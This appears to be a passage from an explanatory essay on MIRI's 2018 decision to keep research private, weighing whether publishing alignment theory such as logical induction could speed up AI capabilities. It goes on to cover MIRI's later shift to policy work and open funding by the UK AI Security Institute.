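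Nate Soares quoted Salamon in *2018 Update*, a post he wrote with several colleagues to announce a much broader policy. MIRI would now keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety.

### Two precedents

Soares used two older pieces of mathematics to explain when publishing would be safe. The first was interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits, so long calculations pick up rounding errors. A program that uses interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and carries both through every step. If a room is between 2.9 and 3.1 metres long and between 1.9 and 2.1 metres wide, its area is between 5.51 and 6.51 square metres. The user learns how large the error can be, but the computer does at least twice the work. Interval arithmetic makes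 calculations more reliable, and Soares pointed out that discovering it carries no risk of speeding up matrix multiplication. He thought MIRI should spread results like this as widely as possible, so that capabilities researchers would adopt them.

His other precedent was probability theory. It can't classify pictures of cats by itself, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. But researchers relied on probability and statistics to discover machine learning, and they still use both to think about their algorithms. For example, developers usually train a classifier to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If the picture shows a cat, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 90% gets a penalty of 0.11, and one that gives it 10% gets 2.30. This rule comes from maximum likelihood, a method that statisticians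 developed long before anyone built such a network.

Soares thought it plausible that a successful theory of alignment would open up new directions in capabilities research in the same way. In that case, he was much less sure that publishing would do good.

In his reply to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, Soares had also used the example of probability theory to argue that a theory of logical uncertainty would help engineers design safe systems. If that comparison is right, the theory is risky to publish for the same reason it is useful. A result that resembles interval arithmetic is safe to publish, but someone then has to persuade developers to accept the overhead.

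### Which precedent fits a given result?

One test of whether a result advances capabilities is to apply it to a working system and see whether the system gives better answers with the same total amount of computation. If it does, the result is already a capability advance. Interval arithmetic, by contrast, takes longer than ordinary arithmetic to give roughly the same answer, but it guarantees bounds on the error.

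Probability theory would have passed this test as harmless for most of its history. In 1654, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, more than 350 years before neural networks became good at classifying photographs. So what other people could build from the idea also matters, and that is harder to judge. Even interval arithmetic can save computation. Suppose a program is searching for a function's lowest value and has found a point where the value is 3. If interval arithmetic shows that the function is at least 5 throughout some region, the program can skip that region.

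Later research can also make a theory faster to apply. The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues described in 2023 need far less computing time than the known algorithm for logical induction. They aren't yet a practical advance, but they suggest that anyone judging in 2016 whether the theory was dangerous could not have relied on one algorithm being slow.

The clearest evidence that publishing a result speeds AI development would be capabilities research that uses it, but by then it would be too late to withdraw the result. Soares concluded that MIRI should be cautious and delay releases, possibly for a very long time.

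### How the theory could raise capabilities

Better guesses about unproved claims would help any system that searches for proofs or plans. Suppose a theorem prover has ten intermediate statements to try, only one of which works, and each attempt takes an hour. Trying them in random order takes 5.5 hours on average, while a good ranking might cut this to one or two. The mathematical results of 2026 show how valuable good guesses are, but they are not evidence that the theory would produce such guesses, because the AI systems behind the results apparently learned to guess through training.

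The theory could also help a system decide what to compute. In standard probability theory, thinking has no value, because a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A theory of logical uncertainty can assign a value to a calculation before anyone does it. Suppose an agent estimates that plan A is worth 0.7 and plan B is worth 0.5. An hour of analysis would show that B is worth either 0.9, with 20% probability, or 0.4. The analysis gives the agent a 20% chance of gaining 0.2 by switching to B, so it is worth 0.04. The agent should do it if the hour would be worth less than that spent on something else.

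Logical induction doesn't supply this skill, so for now this way of raising capabilities is only a possibility.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training signals could take less computation to produce. On random networks, the method of Wu and colleagues can estimate the average loss with far less computation than sampling, although training with it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The method suits problems where people can define the inputs and the loss formally, such as board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. Developers train systems on such problems to make them more capable, so a more efficient method would benefit capabilities as well as safety.

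Wu and colleagues also cite a 2022 paper by Fischer and colleagues, who used a simpler version of the method to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. So this kind of training can work outside purely random networks, at least on a small scale.

### How it could slow AI down

Developers might adopt methods that are slower but easier to understand. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a replacement for gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. According to Soares, the replacement had to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but it could be slower or less efficient than modern machine learning. A developer who switched to it would probably make slower progress, at least at first. MIRI never announced a working replacement, and a developer with competitors would have a reason not to switch.

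Safety checks could also increase the computation needed for training. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center hopes that the center's plan to monitor networks during training will impose only "a manageable alignment tax", meaning that making a system safe would take a tolerable amount of extra resources. If the checks doubled the computation needed for training, a developer whose computing power doubled every year would fall about a year behind. Nobody knows the real figure, because the method doesn't yet work on trained networks. A good check might speed up releases if doubts about safety had been delaying them.

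Finally, the theory could attract people who would otherwise work on capabilities. In 2018 MIRI was recruiting software engineers as well as mathematicians. But MIRI spent no more than $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, so it can't have drawn many people away from the AI industry.

### What secrecy was supposed to achieve

Danger was only one of the reasons for the 2018 policy. Soares reported that researchers were avoiding whole areas of thought because any new idea might help capabilities, and they had not had time to work out whether it would. When MIRI held retreats where everyone knew the ideas would stay private, researchers said they could think more freely. The policy let them have an idea first and judge its safety before anyone released it. They would also spend less time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders.

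The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that staff also felt research went faster after they moved during the pandemic to rural areas, where many of them lived and worked together. Some of the benefit of the private retreats may therefore have come from quiet surroundings and good company rather than secrecy.

MIRI expected secrecy to be expensive, and Soares listed the costs:

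- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, because fewer people could try working with it.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights.
- MIRI would get fewer ideas and less criticism from outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and have social costs.

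Soares planned to offset some of the harm to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing other researchers, but he expected the remaining drawbacks to take full effect. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

The tiling problem, which concerns agents that can approve successors like themselves, shows how this could happen. Soares said in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI's update two years later did not mention the paper, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues were still publishing new approaches to tiling. They might have benefited from seeing Soares's solution earlier.

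Secrecy can also delay a result's effects only until someone else finds the result. The method Wu and colleagues use to estimate a network's output has a long public history. Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published formulas for the average output of several kinds of neuron in 1999, and Fischer and colleagues took a very similar approach to whole networks in 2022. If the Alignment Research Center had kept its version secret, capabilities researchers could still have started from these papers.

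### Is early theory any use to engineers?

Soares was not very worried about slowing other researchers because he thought early theory was of little use to most of them. He wrote that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and that MIRI had never meant them to. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electricity and magnetism. Engineers could ignore those notebooks and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to express the same ideas in a few equations.

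A few years before logical induction, nobody could write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle. Soares was excited by having such a theory at all, rather than by any particular theorem or algorithm. He called this kind of progress "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

Publishing a theory that engineers can't use does little to make their systems more capable or safer. The immediate effect is on other theorists, who can develop the idea further, and Soares considered losing their collaboration a real drawback of not publishing. But they are also the people most likely to make the theory practical, whatever its uses. Most of the benefit and most of the danger of publishing an early result therefore come from the same small group.

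### Short timelines

Soares thought publishing was less risky if advanced AI was close. If deep learning was about to produce AI with human-level general abilities, a new theory would not have time to influence capabilities research. It would matter mainly if people could apply it directly to deep learning systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI was very close.

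Progress since then has strengthened his point about short timelines. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers forecast how long human-level general AI would take, and MIRI (2024) reported a median of nine years.

But the point assumes that people need years to turn a theory into working methods. AI systems that can solve major open problems in mathematics may be able to do this much faster, so a theory published shortly before very advanced AI arrives could still affect it. Such systems might also discover the theory themselves, which would make secrecy less effective.

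### What became of MIRI's private research

In December 2020 MIRI announced that its leaders were moving away from the research directions they had adopted in 2017. Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main focus, partly because progress was too slow. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue the work.

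The private project aimed to build new foundations for AI in software. The theory of logical uncertainty belonged to a separate line of research, so the project's failure was not a failure of the theory. Meanwhile, MIRI continued its work on agent foundations and published some of it, including a revised version of Kosoy and Appel's paper on optimal estimators.

The failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake either, since ambitious research often fails when it's published too. But MIRI had expected secrecy to reduce outside criticism, which might have helped Soares work out what went wrong. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the project produced ideas that would have raised capabilities. If it produced none, the policy had drawbacks but prevented no harm.

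In 2023 MIRI changed direction again and put policy and public communication ahead of research. It said that alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction, and that it now had more hope of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people should not attempt to solve alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence. One colleague disagreed, arguing that MIRI could contribute more through research in the medium to long term.

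MIRI's agent foundations team left in June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it become an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella. A reader asked why an organisation that wanted to buy time for research would not fund that research. Someone from MIRI's side replied that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, but was glad that the research existed.

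In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month. By December 2025, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only "a small amount" of alignment research of its own.

MIRI, which once tried to limit the effect of its own discoveries on capabilities, now wants governments to stop the whole field. A halt would make the question of whether to publish more important. If it lasted long enough, researchers would have time to develop a theory that made AI safer. But Soares argued in 2018 that a theory was most likely to raise capabilities if people had plenty of time to develop it for that purpose.

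### Ten years after *Logical Induction*

The published algorithm for logical induction is too slow to run in any deployed AI system. Developers could have borrowed ideas from it, but there is no well-known example of a deployed system that uses them. So far, the release seems to have done little to speed up AI or to make deployed systems safer. But ten years is a short time for a theory of this kind, and nobody could have guessed what probability theory would do for computing ten years after Pascal and Fermat's letters.

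The Alignment Research Center works much more openly than MIRI did after 2018. Wu and colleagues published their code along with their theorems. In an account of the center's agenda, the researcher proposes handing parts of it to academics. One would extend the estimates to transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, and another would study Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computers. This would put more people to work on the safety problem, but companies that train transformers would also be interested in a fast estimator for them.

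The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, helped fund Wu and colleagues' work through a fund called the Alignment Project. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants to explain how they will share their findings or put them into practice. None of its five assessment criteria mentions the risk that a project might speed up capabilities. Successful applicants may also receive private investment to develop commercial products for alignment. The fund has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, and its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. These companies could profit from more capable AI.

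AISI shares many of its tools and findings but keeps some of its work private. Its public research agenda omits details of its work on dual-use science, which people could use to cause harm as well as good.

Partial secrecy may be getting harder to maintain. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, and what this means for restricting access to such tools. Similarly, publishing a theorem about reasoning but holding back the code would offer little protection if an AI agent could write the code from the theorem.
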